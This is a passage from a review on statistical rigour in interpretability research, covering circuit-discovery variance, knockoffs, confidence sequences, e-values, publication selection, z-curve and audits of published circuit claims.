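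Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small matches a verb to its subject. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for indirect object identification (IOI), the task in Mahale's study. For example, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuits in GPT-2 small grouped mainly by the order of the names, while those in Pythia-160M grouped by finer details of the template's wording.

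Circuits with different connections may still perform the same calculation, however. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a sequence-copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits looked different for rare and common tokens, but connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model above the smallest size, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The low overlap that Wu and colleagues found therefore does not by itself show that the model works differently on different templates.

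A more direct test is to take a circuit found on one version of a task and try it on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this for 136 pairs of versions that differed in wording, complexity or subject. Both circuits worked on the other version in only 43 pairs, one did in 86, and neither did in seven. In one task, the model was given a list of objects and the boxes they were in, and had to name the object in a certain box. A circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on held-out prompts of the same kind, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A team that tested it only on questions about the first object would have concluded that it generalized well.

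Shared templates also reduce the information in the data. Suppose a team has ten templates with 100 prompts each, and the results for two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.2. For a claim about the task in general, the 1,000 prompts then carry about as much information as 48 independent ones (1,000/(1 + 99 · 0.2)). A p-value that treats all 1,000 as independent will be much too small. Guo and colleagues assume that their groups of prompts are independent when they compute confidence intervals, and they mention clusters of prompts with the same template as a case for future work.

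Holding out entire templates avoids the problem, but the team needs enough of them. Suppose it counts each template as one observation and checks whether a latent's effect has the predicted direction in all of them. If each direction is equally likely under the null, five templates will all match the prediction by chance in 1 of 32 cases. A Bonferroni correction for 100 candidates requires a p-value of at most 0.0005, so the team would need at least 11 templates, all matching the prediction.

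### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are decoy variables used to estimate how many nulls a selection method picks. The researcher generates a decoy for each latent without using the labels, and gives it the same correlations with the other latents as the original has. If the decoys are good enough, swapping any latent with its decoy leaves the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged.

The researcher then trains one classifier on the latents and decoys together. For each latent, the statistic W is the absolute weight the classifier gives to the latent minus the absolute weight it gives to the decoy. If a latent adds nothing to the prediction once the other latents are available, the classifier has no reason to prefer it to its decoy, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values is therefore an estimate of how many of the large positive values come from nulls.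 The threshold is the smallest t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

The method divides an estimate of the number of false discoveries by the number of discoveries, as Sorić's ratio does, but it computes the estimate from the decoys instead of from α and m. It keeps the false discovery rate at or below q however the latents depend on each other, provided that the decoys have the right distribution.

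Enkhbayar used this method on the 512 latents he had kept from Pythia-70M, with a target rate of 10%. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. The ratio had to be at most 0.1, so no more than 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or less. Enkhbayar writes that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", but the guarantee covers only the average over repetitions, so the share in this list could be higher.

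He also concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and the rest do not. But a latent that fails the test isn't necessarily null, and his results suggest that some of the latents that failed do carry information. W was positive for 332 latents, so it was negative for at most 180. Nulls should split about evenly between positive and negative, so at most about 180 of the positive values should come from nulls. That leaves 150 latents with information, give or take 20. About 117 of them should be among the 129 selected, so a few dozen are probably among the rest. The number could be higher, because latents with weak effects can also have a negative W.

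The null hypothesis also differs from "this latent is unrelated to sentiment". If two latents are near-duplicates, neither adds much once the classifier has the other, so the method may select neither, even if both correlate strongly with sentiment.

The most doubtful assumption is the distribution of the decoys. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution with the same covariances as the latents. His abstract mentions this, though his introduction says that the guarantee doesn't assume normality. Latents in a sparse autoencoder are never negative and are often exactly zero, whereas a normal variable almost never equals zero. The third-highest latent in his ranking was active in only 5% of the sentences. A classifier may make better use of such a latent than of its decoy even when the latent is null. W would then no longer be equally likely to be positive or negative, so the surplus of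 positive values would be a poor measure of how many latents carry information, and the 10% limit might not hold.

Other parts of the evidence are weaker than they look:

- The decoys are random, and Enkhbayar used a single random seed. A different draw would probably have given a somewhat different list, and repeating the analysis would show which latents stay on it.
- The 77.4% accuracy comes from the same sentences that he used to train the classifier. The text attributes this figure to a classifier with all 1,024 latents and decoys, although a caption attributes it to the selected latents alone. A simple least-squares classifier with 1,024 columns of pure noise would get about 72% of 4,096 balanced training labels right.
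- Selected latents had an average W 5.4 times as large as the average absolute W of the others. Some of this gap is automatic, because he selected the latents for their high W. Taking the top quarter of normally distributed noise gives a ratio of about 2.

The search also left out the 32,256 latents with lower average activity, so a rarely active latent strongly connected to sentiment could not appear in the results.

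### Confidence sequences

Knockoffs require a fixed dataset, but when researchers test circuits, they often run interventions one at a time and stop when the result looks clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only for one sample size, chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. A team can check the results as often as it likes and stop at any point, and the interval will still be valid.

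Asiaee applies this idea to interventions in neural networks. The researcher first specifies a population of prompts, a way of choosing interventions and a score between 0 and 1, and then updates the interval after each run. In the simpler version, the researcher divides the allowed error probability δ among all possible sample sizes, with 6δ/(π²n²) for sample size n. These amounts add up to δ. After n runs, the margin of error is

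√(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)), where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²).

With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 runs, this gives the margin of about 7 percentage points in the researcher's comparison of five circuits. The margin would have been 3.0 points if he had fixed the sample size in advance and used the corresponding formula.

The more sensitive version works like a series of bets. For each possible average score, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit and bets that the true average is different. If the proposed average is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The confidence interval leaves out every average against which the gambler has reached 20. This version usually gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. Asiaee tested it in 500 simulated runs with a check after every ten samples, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

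If a team scans K components and picks the one with the best result, Asiaee's simplest correction is to use δ/K for each component. With the simpler method and 2,000 runs per component, the margin grows only from 7.0 points for one component to 7.8 for 144 and 8.6 for 32,768. The main drawback is computing time, because 2,000 runs for each of 32,768 latents would total more than 65 million.

Asiaee's five circuits for the IOI task contained 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, which move information between words. He patched each circuit's activations from the original prompt into a run on an altered one, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name returned. With the betting method, the lower limit on recovery was above 90% for all five circuits after 102 to 118 runs. Showing that recovery was above 95% took 357 to 1,545 runs.

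These results are strong evidence that each set of heads restores most of the behaviour on average for this kind of prompt, but they don't show which circuit the model uses. If three heads pass the test, the other ten in the largest circuit may be unnecessary, or they may matter in situations the test doesn't cover. The rest of the network also keeps running during the test and may contribute to the recovery. Asiaee acknowledges that his method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but can't establish whether an explanation captures the causal structure of interest. Repeating the search may not identify the circuit either, because Makou and colleagues obtained different circuits for the same task even when they repeated the extraction with the same group of tokens.

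It is also hard to judge how demanding a 90% threshold is without comparing it with random circuits. In another experiment, Asiaee reduced a layer of a handwritten-digit classifier from 512 units to 256 chosen at random, then swapped activations between images and checked whether the reduced network gave the same answer as the original. When he swapped about 10% of the units, the reduced network agreed with the original 95% of the time and passed the 90% threshold after 249 runs. When he swapped about half, agreement fell to 52%, and none of the reduced networks passed. As with steering, the claim depends on the strength of the intervention.

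The guarantee holds only if the prompts are drawn independently from the population the claim is about. Shared templates cause the same problem here as in held-out tests, because a narrow interval around 97% may describe recovery only on the few template sentences used to generate the prompts.

### E-values and continuous monitoring

The gambler's money is an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null is true. A large e-value is evidence against the null. If the null is true, the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1/20, so rejecting the null when the e-value is 20 or more gives a test with α = 0.05.

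Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values. Their method, e-BH, sorts m e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least m/(kq), where q is the limit on the false discovery rate. It then rejects the nulls with the k largest e-values. To report 20 of 32,768 latents with q set to 10%, a team needs 20 e-values of at least 16,384.

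The limit holds however the tests depend on one another. If the procedure makes R discoveries, each has an e-value of at least m/(Rq). Each false discovery adds 1/R to the share of false discoveries, and 1/R is at most q/m times its e-value. The share is therefore at most q/m times the sum of the e-values of all the true nulls. Each of the m0 true nulls has an e-value that averages at most 1, so the expected share is at most q·m0/m. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the tests are related, so correlated latents don't affect the guarantee. They can still produce an occasional list that is mostly false, as in Kanduri and colleagues' shuffled datasets.

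In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (2026), Khera used e-BH to test whether latents are necessary for a model's behaviour. He built up an e-value for each latent by ablating it on one prompt after another. Of 89 candidate latents for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, six passed with a limit of 5%, which required each to have an e-value of at least 297. Five of the six already had published interpretations that fit the task. Because Khera tested the effect of ablation, his limit applies to a causal claim, while Enkhbayar's applies to prediction.

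Knockoffs with normally distributed decoys found nothing in Khera's data, possibly because the decoys were poor or because of the threshold rule. The numerator of the rule's ratio is at least 1, so with a limit of 5% the method can't report fewer than 20 latents. If Khera used that rule at the same limit, knockoffs couldn't have produced a list of six.

E-values usually make a test less sensitive. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the actual false discovery rate of e-BH is often far below the limit, so it misses effects it could have reported. The loss is especially large for a team that has only p-values and must convert them. One valid conversion is 1/√p − 1. A latent needs a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁹ to reach an e-value of 16,384 this way, compared with 0.00006 for the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

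The advantage is that a team can update the e-values after every prompt and stop when the list looks good, for example when it reaches ten latents. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* that each latent's e-value must then remain valid even when the decision to stop depends on the other latents' results. This can fail if past results for one latent contain information about future results for another. Drawing every prompt independently from the same population should prevent the problem. Working through the prompts template by template might not, because early results could then reveal what the next prompts will show.

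A team can also use e-values to account for the different versions of an analysis it tried. The average of several e-values is a valid e-value, however closely related the analyses are. If a latent has an e-value of 40,000 in one version and almost zero in 19 others, the average is about 2,000, which would still be enough to pass in a search like Khera's. The average has to include all 20 versions, so this only works if the team keeps the 19 weak results.

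## Whether the bound can be applied to a whole literature

The methods in the previous section limit the errors in one team's search. Readers see only the published searches, and the share of false discoveries among these can be much higher than any team's limit. This is a problem for the fourth premise, that results from different papers can go into one calculation. Similar disputes in medicine, psychology and finance have focused on the fifth premise, that a high ratio shows most findings are wrong.

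### Selection among papers

Suppose 1,000 teams each search an autoencoder for latents related to some label, and no such latents exist. Every team uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate to 5%. Each team then has a 5% chance of making any discovery, so about 50 teams find something, and only those 50 write papers. If 50 more teams study labels with real effects and publish sound papers, half of the 100 published papers contain nothing but false discoveries, even though every team followed the procedure.

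Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, analyse this problem for groups of hypotheses, which they call families. Here, each team's search is a family. They first show that no procedure can guarantee a low error rate within every family that a researcher selects. If a family contains only true nulls and the researcher selects it because it produced a discovery, all its discoveries are false, however strict the test was. But it is possible to control the average error rate over the selected families. To do this, the researcher multiplies the limit q by the share of families selected, and tests each selected family at the stricter limit

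q · (number of families selected)/(number of families searched).

In the example, the teams would select 100 of 1,050 searches, so the limit falls from 5% to about 0.5%. About five of the 1,000 empty searches still produce a discovery at that limit. The average share of false discoveries over the 100 selected searches is then about 5%, as intended, but this average counts the 45 searches left with no discoveries as zero. If those 45 stay unpublished, readers see about 55 papers, and five of them (9%) are entirely false. Repeating the correction with the smaller number of papers until the limit stops changing gives a limit of 0.25%, with two or three false papers out of 52 or 53. These figures assume that the sound papers' discoveries are strong enough to pass the lower limits.

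The distortion grows as selection becomes stricter. In one of Benjamini and Bogomolov's examples, there are 100 families and every null is true. A researcher selects each family that has at least one p-value below 0.05, then applies the Bonferroni correction within it at 5%. With 20 hypotheses per family, the researcher selects 64% of the families, and an average of 7.6% of those selected contain an error. With two hypotheses per family, the researcher selects only 10% of the families, and an average of 51% of those selected contain an error.

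No author can apply this correction alone, because it requires knowing how many searches went unpublished. Teams would have to register their searches before running them, much as Sorić wanted scientists to register their experiments. The simplest version also assumes that p-values from different families are independent, which is doubtful for interpretability papers because many of them study the same few tasks in GPT-2 small.

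### Counting findings or counting papers

Half the papers in the example are entirely false, but the share of false findings across the literature could be much lower. When an empty search with independent tests finds anything, it usually finds one latent, and the average is about 1.1. Suppose each sound paper reports 100 latents, five of which are false. The literature then contains about 5,055 discoveries, of which 305, or 6%, are false. The average share of false findings per paper is 52.5%.

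A single large paper can greatly change the share of all findings that are false while barely changing the average share per paper. If another team publishes 10,000 latents, 1% of them false, the share across all findings falls from 6% to 2.7%, but the average over papers falls only from 52.5% to 52%.

The difference can also go the other way. Benjamini and Bogomolov give an example with 40 selected families. Thirty-six have one discovery each, all true, and the other four have ten discoveries each, half of them false. The false share averages 5% across the families, but 20 of the 76 discoveries, or 26%, are false. Something similar could happen with autoencoders, because correlated latents can make a search with nothing to find produce hundreds of discoveries at once, as in Kanduri and colleagues' shuffled datasets.

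Adding up m and r across papers and applying Sorić's bound limits the share of all findings that are false, but not the average of this share over papers. The overall share matters to someone who takes features at random from a large public collection, and the average matters to someone deciding whether to believe a single paper. Anyone who claims that most interpretability findings are false therefore needs to specify which of the two they mean.

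### Ioannidis and the prior odds

The best-known argument that most of a literature is false comes from Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. It starts from the prior odds, the ratio of real effects to true nulls among the hypotheses that a field tests. If the prior odds are O, a field that tests O real effects for every true null expects O · power true discoveries and α false ones. The share of discoveries that are true is therefore

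O · power/(O · power + α).

Most discoveries are false if O · power is less than α. With full power, this happens only if O is less than α, which at α = 0.05 means fewer than one real effect for every 20 true nulls. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, puts the formula more simply by saying that a significant result multiplies the prior odds by power/α, which is at most 20 when α = 0.05.

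Sorić's bound has the same turning point. If power is perfect and the prior odds are 0.05, about 9.5% of tests produce a discovery, and the bound is 50%. Ioannidis has to assume the prior odds and the power, whereas Sorić's bound uses the number of discoveries but gives only the maximum share of them that could be false.

One of Ioannidis's examples closely resembles a search through latents. A team tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and ten of the links are real. With 60% power and α = 0.05, only about 0.12% of the significant results are true. This is due as much to the lenient threshold as to the rarity of real effects. With the same ten real links, α = 10^−7 and a power of only 10%, the odds would be 100 to 1 that a significant result is true.

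Ioannidis also adds a term for bias, u, the share of would-be null results that researchers report as findings. If u is 10%, a true null's chance of becoming a finding rises from 5% to 14.5%. Larger samples don't reduce this added error. Even with perfect tests, the share of findings that are true can't exceed O/(O + u), which is 50% when there is one real effect for every ten true nulls and u is 10%.

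Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed with Ioannidis that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but rejected his argument as proof that most published findings are false. His model treats a p-value of 0.001 as if it showed only that p was below 0.05, and even a 10% bias term makes every study much weaker evidence. The only study designs whose findings had more than a 50% probability of being true were those to which Ioannidis had assigned a prior probability of at least 50%, so Goodman and Greenland considered the argument partly circular.

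Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any significance level and that the share of true findings in his examples ranged from 0.1% to 85%. He thought that even without bias, this share would probably stay below 50% for most research other than large or randomized studies. His reply answers the point about p-values, since a reader can put a stricter α into the formula. It doesn't remove the circularity, because his estimate still depends on prior odds that nobody has measured.

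The same objection would apply to a calculation for interpretability, because nobody knows the prior odds that a latent fits a given label, and those odds could differ between labels.

### Estimating the discovery rate from published results

Some researchers have tried to avoid assuming the prior odds by estimating how often tests in a field succeed. They can't simply count significant results in journals, because many tests that found nothing never appear there. A method called z-curve tries to work out the number of missing tests from the significant results alone:

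1. Convert each significant p-value into a z-value, the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero. For a two-sided test, p = 0.05 corresponds to a z-value of 1.96.
2. Fit a mixture of bell curves, centred at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 6, to the part of the distribution above 1.96. Each curve represents tests with a certain power.
3. Extend the fitted curves below 1.96 to estimate how many tests were not significant. This gives the expected discovery rate, the share of all tests that produced a discovery before selection.
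4. Put this rate into Sorić's bound, which becomes (1/rate − 1) · α/(1 − α).

When most published z-values are only just above 1.96, the method estimates that many more fell below it, whereas many values at 4 or 5 imply that tests were powerful and few failed.

Schimmack and Bartoš applied z-curve to clinical trials in five medical journals, using one result from each of about 6,000 abstracts. *False Positive Psychology?* applied it to a psychology journal, once to all the tests and once to the tests of each paper's main claim, which researchers had picked by hand. Replication Index's *Estimating Power, Publication Bias, and the False Discovery Risk of Psychological Science* used more than a million automatically extracted results from 120 psychology journals. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

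| Results | Expected discovery rate | Maximum false share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials since 2000 | 30% (20–41%) | 13% (8–21%) | Schimmack and Bartoš |
| One psychology journal, all tests through 2024 | not given in the abstract | 15% (6–32%) | *False Positive Psychology?* |
| The same journal, main claims, 2003–2018 | not given in the abstract | 20% (7–52%) | *False Positive Psychology?* |
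| 120 psychology journals, 2010–2020 | 47% (42–53%) | 5–7% | Replication Index |

These figures all estimate the maximum false discovery rate. Bartoš and Schimmack (2025), in *Z-Curve Plot*, call this maximum the false discovery risk because the actual rate remains unknown. The estimates are evidence against the claim that most findings in these journals are false, though the interval for the psychology journal's main claims extends to 52%. Estimates of 80% would not have been evidence for the claim, because the maximum can be far above the actual rate, as in the earlier example of 1,000 weak effects.

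Researchers can also calculate a minimum false-positive risk, but only by assuming the prior odds again. Huber (2026) did this for 3,313 significant outcomes from trials in anaesthesia and pain medicine in *Estimating the historical minimum false‐positive risk of statistically significant reported outcomes*. If real effects and true nulls are equally common, the median minimum risk is 5% across all these outcomes and 23% for those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05.

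### Criticism of z-curve

One criticism of the third step is that significant results contain very little information about nonsignificant tests, so small errors in the fit can produce large errors in the estimate. Erik van Zwet (2026), in *concerns about the z curve method*, simulated sets of 100 studies in which the null was true in a quarter of the studies and the rest had about 98% power. In 40 of 100 simulations, z-curve estimated that there were no true nulls. Its 95% intervals for the discovery rate contained the true value only 65% of the time.

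Schimmack, who helped develop z-curve, called this scenario unrealistic because studies in most fields don't divide so sharply into nulls and near-certain successes. Van Zwet therefore tried a smoother mixture in *Once more about the z-curve method* (2026). The actual discovery rate was 25%, but the estimates averaged 35%, which would lower Sorić's bound from 16% to 10%. Schimmack and his co-author František Bartoš accepted that this scenario was realistic, but objected that each simulation had only about 25 significant results. In Schimmack's simulation with 500, the intervals contained the true value 95% of the time.

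The dispute is now mostly about how many results are enough. The software warns users who have fewer than 300 significant results, while Schimmack thinks 50 are usually enough. An analysis of interpretability research that used one result per paper would need at least 50 papers with usable p-values, and preferably 300.

A second criticism is that z-curve assumes a result's chance of publication depends on its significance and on the study's power. In a commentary, Pek and colleagues (2026) simulated other kinds of selection, found that z-curve's estimates could be biased, and recommended against using the method to evaluate research. They also reviewed 278 published applications of z-curve. Of these, 48% didn't report whether the p-values came from the papers' main findings, and 69% may have violated the assumption that p-values are independent.

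Schimmack and Soto (2026), in *A Response to Pek et al.'s Commentary on Z-Curve*, concede that z-curve overestimates the discovery rate if researchers publish larger significant effects and hold back smaller ones. They reply that other methods of correcting for selection have the same weakness, and that there is little evidence of such selection in practice. This defence may be good for psychology, but it would be poor for interpretability, where teams often rank latents by effect size and report those at the top. For example, one search kept the ten GPT-4o latents that most strongly produced misaligned answers. From only very large z-values, z-curve would estimate that nearly all tests reach significance and give a bound that is much too low.

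P-hacking, the practice of trying several analyses until one is significant, causes a different problem. Schneck (2023), in *Are most published research findings false?*, collected 487,996 test results from psychology papers, 73% of them significant. He constructed seven scenarios with different amounts of p-hacking, unpublished results, power and real effects, and each scenario roughly reproduces the 73%. The share of false discoveries ranged from 0.6% to 88% across the scenarios. Schneck thinks the share of true hypotheses cannot be estimated from such data. Of the two scenarios he finds most plausible, one has 11.5% false discoveries and the other 42.6%, if p-hacking explains the surplus of significant results.

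Applying Sorić's bound to the 73% would give a maximum of 1.9%. The 88% scenario exceeds this because p-hacking has raised the chance that a true null becomes a discovery from 5% to more than 70%, so α = 0.05 is the wrong input. Z-curve can sometimes detect the problem, because p-hacked results tend to pile up just above the threshold. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* describes a simulation in which heavy p-hacking made 39% of discoveries false. Z-curve estimated a maximum of 100%, with an interval from 46% to 100%, which is valid as a maximum but far above the actual share.

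### The dispute over stock returns

Finance researchers have searched for patterns in stock returns much as interpretability researchers search for latents. A predictor is a company characteristic, such as a ratio from its accounts, that separates stocks with high future returns from those with low ones. Researchers have published hundreds of predictors, and the number of possible ratios is enormous. In 2016, Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued that most claimed findings in financial economics are likely false.

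*Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (Chen, 2021) reaches the opposite conclusion using a version of αm/r, a cruder limit that differs only slightly from Sorić's bound. Chen divides 5% by the share of all tests that are significant. Selection makes the published share unusable, so he replaces it with the share found by researchers who tested accounting ratios without any theory. In one set of 29,000 such ratios, 33% were significant, which gives a maximum false share of 15%. Across three studies of this kind, the share was nearly always at least 20%, which gives a maximum of 25%. At least 75% of published predictors are therefore true, provided that researchers with a theory get significant results at least as often as those without one.

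The limit on the share of discoveries that are false depends on how researchers measure returns. When returns are weighted by company size and not adjusted for risk, only 10.7% of the blindly tested ratios are significant. This puts the limit at 47%, or 41% with Storey's method of estimating how many null hypotheses are true.

Chen argues that the disagreement with Harvey, Liu and Zhu is about the meaning of "false", since their data imply a similar error rate. According to Chen, they applied a Bonferroni correction to 296 published predictors, found that 158 (53%) no longer passed, and called those false discoveries. But a predictor that fails a strict test can still be real. When Chen simulated Harvey, Liu and Zhu's model, only about 9% of the predictors with a t-statistic above 2 had a true return of zero. Some simulated predictors that failed the Bonferroni test had true returns of 0.75%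 a month or more, which would be valuable to an investor.

Chen is right about the statistical definition, and critics of interpretability could make the same mistake. If half the published latents failed a Bonferroni correction, this would show that the evidence for those latents is weak by a strict standard, but not that they are false.

But "true" has a narrow meaning in Chen's result. He tests whether a predictor's average return differs from zero, and doesn't assess the papers' explanations for the returns. He also cites evidence that published strategies have not been profitable in recent years after trading costs. An investor or an economist could reasonably call many of these findings disappointing, even if at least 75% are true.

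His method would be easy to copy in interpretability, because anyone can test all the latents in a public autoencoder against many labels and count the significant correlations. If 20% of the tests were significant at α = 0.05, at most a quarter of those correlations would be false. But as in the earlier example with a million prompts, the bound could be low regardless of what the latents do in the model.

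### What interpretability papers would have to supply

A z-curve analysis needs a p-value, or an estimate and its standard error, from each paper. Most scores for features and circuits come with neither, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* notes that researchers don't agree on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable. Asiaee recommends that teams report the uncorrected estimate for a component alongside an interval corrected for the number of components they scanned, which would fill part of this gap.

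The analysis also needs one clear claim per paper, and the choice of claim can determine the result. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*, a review of research on features meant to limit gambling, ran z-curve 13 times on the same studies because its authors often found it hard to identify the main test. The maximum false share ranged from 4% to 46%, depending on which p-value they took from each study.

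Interpretability papers may be even harder to classify. When Lin and Liu extended their audit to 30 papers, two people independently read each abstract and recorded what kind of claim it made, such as an explicit causal claim or a mere association. They disagreed about the kind of claim for six papers, and about whether the authors had disclosed their assumptions for 13.

The p-values must also refer to comparable nulls. In psychology and medicine, the null is usually no difference between groups. An interpretability paper might compare its result with shuffled labels, random circuits, an untrained network or an effect of zero. A latent could have a z-value of 8 against shuffled labels and 1 against untrained networks. Pooling both kinds of z-value would produce a discovery rate that describes neither kind of claim.

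The last requirement is a model of what goes unpublished. Z-curve has one, but that model doesn't fit teams that select latents by rank, effect size and ease of interpretation. A better model would need data on complete searches, including failed ones, and very few papers provide it. Even with that data, the results would be less informative than the same number of independent results if many came from the same models, autoencoders and prompts.

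A public autoencoder lets researchers count candidates and repeat a search. Otherwise, interpretability papers generally lack what a literature-wide estimate needs, so the fourth premise fails for now. No calculation from published papers can currently give a meaningful value of Sorić's bound for the field.

### What an audit could count

Lin and Liu's larger audit can't replace a survey of statistical reporting. It found no section on causal assumptions in any of the 30 papers, but the two readers worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show what is in the full text. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) examined the methods sections of five papers. Its authors point out that a methods section shows what a paper states but can't show what the researchers did, since they may have run checks they didn't report.

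A more useful audit would start from a complete list of papers that report features, circuits or probes, for example all those from one year at the main machine learning conferences and on the laboratories' own research pages. It would draw a random sample, and two people would read each full paper and record the following:

- the main claim, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, and whether it concerns correlation, training, effect or mechanism
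- how many candidates, layers, prompt sets and scores the team tried
- how many candidates passed, and how many the paper describes
- the threshold, and whether the team set it before seeing the results
- the null or baseline, and any p-value or standard error
- whether the team tested its selected candidates on separate data

With 200 papers, the margin of error for each percentage would be at most about 7 points, compared with 18 points for 30 papers. The auditors could also ask the authors about anything missing, which worked well for Vul and colleagues in their study of brain imaging.

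Such a count would describe how papers report their searches. To estimate how many findings are false, the auditors would have to retest some of those findings. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) describes a discouraging precedent in genetics, where only six of the 166 reported gene-disease links that researchers had studied at least three times replicated consistently.

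Suppose the auditors draw one published claim at random from each of 200 papers and test it on new prompts at α = 0.05. False claims pass 5% of the time, and true ones pass with a probability equal to the power of the new test. If s is the share that pass, the share of false claims is

(power − s)/(power − α).

This calculation doesn't require knowing the size of the original searches, the number of unpublished papers or the prior odds, because the sample consists of published claims that were selected without the new data. If 60% pass, at most 42% of the claims are false. If the power is only 70%, the same pass rate means 15% are false. A pass rate above 52.5% would mean most of the claims are true, whatever the power.

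Unlike Sorić's bound, a retest could also show that most claims are false. If the retest's power is at least 90%, any pass rate below 47.5% implies that most are false. With 200 claims, the auditors would need to observe a rate of about 40% or lower to be confident of this. They can raise the power by using more prompts, which is usually much easier than recruiting more patients.

The auditors would have to decide how small an effect still counts, since no test has 90% power for arbitrarily small effects. Selection often inflates published effects, so the auditors might design each retest to detect an effect half as large as the one reported, and count the claim as false if the true effect is smaller. Each retest would also need a null that matches the claim. Outside auditors could retest only claims about models and autoencoders they can run themselves, which excludes most work on the largest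 commercial models.

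## What audits and random baselines show about published interpretability findings

Nobody seems to have retested a random sample of published claims about features or circuits. The direct evidence comes from tests of a few well-known circuits, comparisons between trained and random networks, and studies that repeat an analysis with a new seed or new data. Some of the results are figures such as 30% or 7%, where a reader might expect close to 100%. These figures don't measure the share of findings that are true, and most of them put only weak limits on it.

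### Strict tests of six circuits

In 2024, Shi and colleagues tested six circuits that other researchers had described. Two belong to small transformers compiled from written programs, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained models. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The remaining two are GPT-2 small's circuits for the IOI task and for the "greater-than" task, in which the model is given a sentence about a war that began in 1973 and has to complete it with a later year.

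Three strict tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to get the better score. The circuit's chance has to be between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: after the researcher removes the circuit, the performance of the remaining network is unrelated to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any one of the circuit's connections changes its score more than removing an irrelevant connection usually would. Shi and colleagues estimated the effect of irrelevant connections by adding random paths to the circuit.

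| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Small transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Toy transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Toy transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits from trained models failed nine of their twelve tests. The null hypothesis in each test is that the circuit is ideal, so a rejection is the discovery of a flaw, however small. A circuit that scores very slightly lower than the model on every prompt fails the equivalence test just as clearly as one that can't do the task at all. The minimality failures are easier to interpret, because Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit without making either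 circuit less faithful. The published circuits were too large, but their remaining connections may still matter. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often those tests miss a real flaw.

Two more flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones. To pass the sufficiency test, a circuit has to reproduce the model's behaviour better than at least 90% of random circuits do. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits that contained 90% of the model, and the other two passed against random circuits with 30% of it. Passing is easier than it sounds, because if a task needs 30 particular connections, a random selection of 90% of the model includes all 30 only about 4% of the time.

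The other flexible test compares the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing a random one of the same size. Removing each of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, this was still true of every circuit except the docstring circuit.

The claim that the circuit matters for the task therefore has good support in all four cases, but the claim that the circuit is exactly the part of the network that does the task does not have good support, at least for IOI and greater-than.

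### Circuit claims with a known error rate

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made new circuit claims and tested them under much stricter rules. The researchers studied seven models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks: IOI, naming a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. In each model, they searched for small sets of attention heads that carry the answer. A set succeeds on a prompt if replacing its heads' final outputs with those from a second prompt makes the model switch to the second prompt's answer. They then registered claims such as "at most two heads are enough to succeed on more than 90% of prompts" and tested them on new prompts using e-values.

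The team tested 223 claims, and 220 passed. The e-BH procedure limits the expected share of false claims among these to 5.1%. This is good evidence that researchers can make circuit claims with few false discoveries, but we can infer little from it about earlier papers, because the team registered only claims that had already succeeded in a pilot. There are also fewer separate findings than claims, because some claims imply others. The claims cover 16 combinations of model and task, with seven thresholds and two circuit sizes for each. If two heads are enough for a success rate of 90%, then at most two are enough for 80%, and at most three are enough for 90%.

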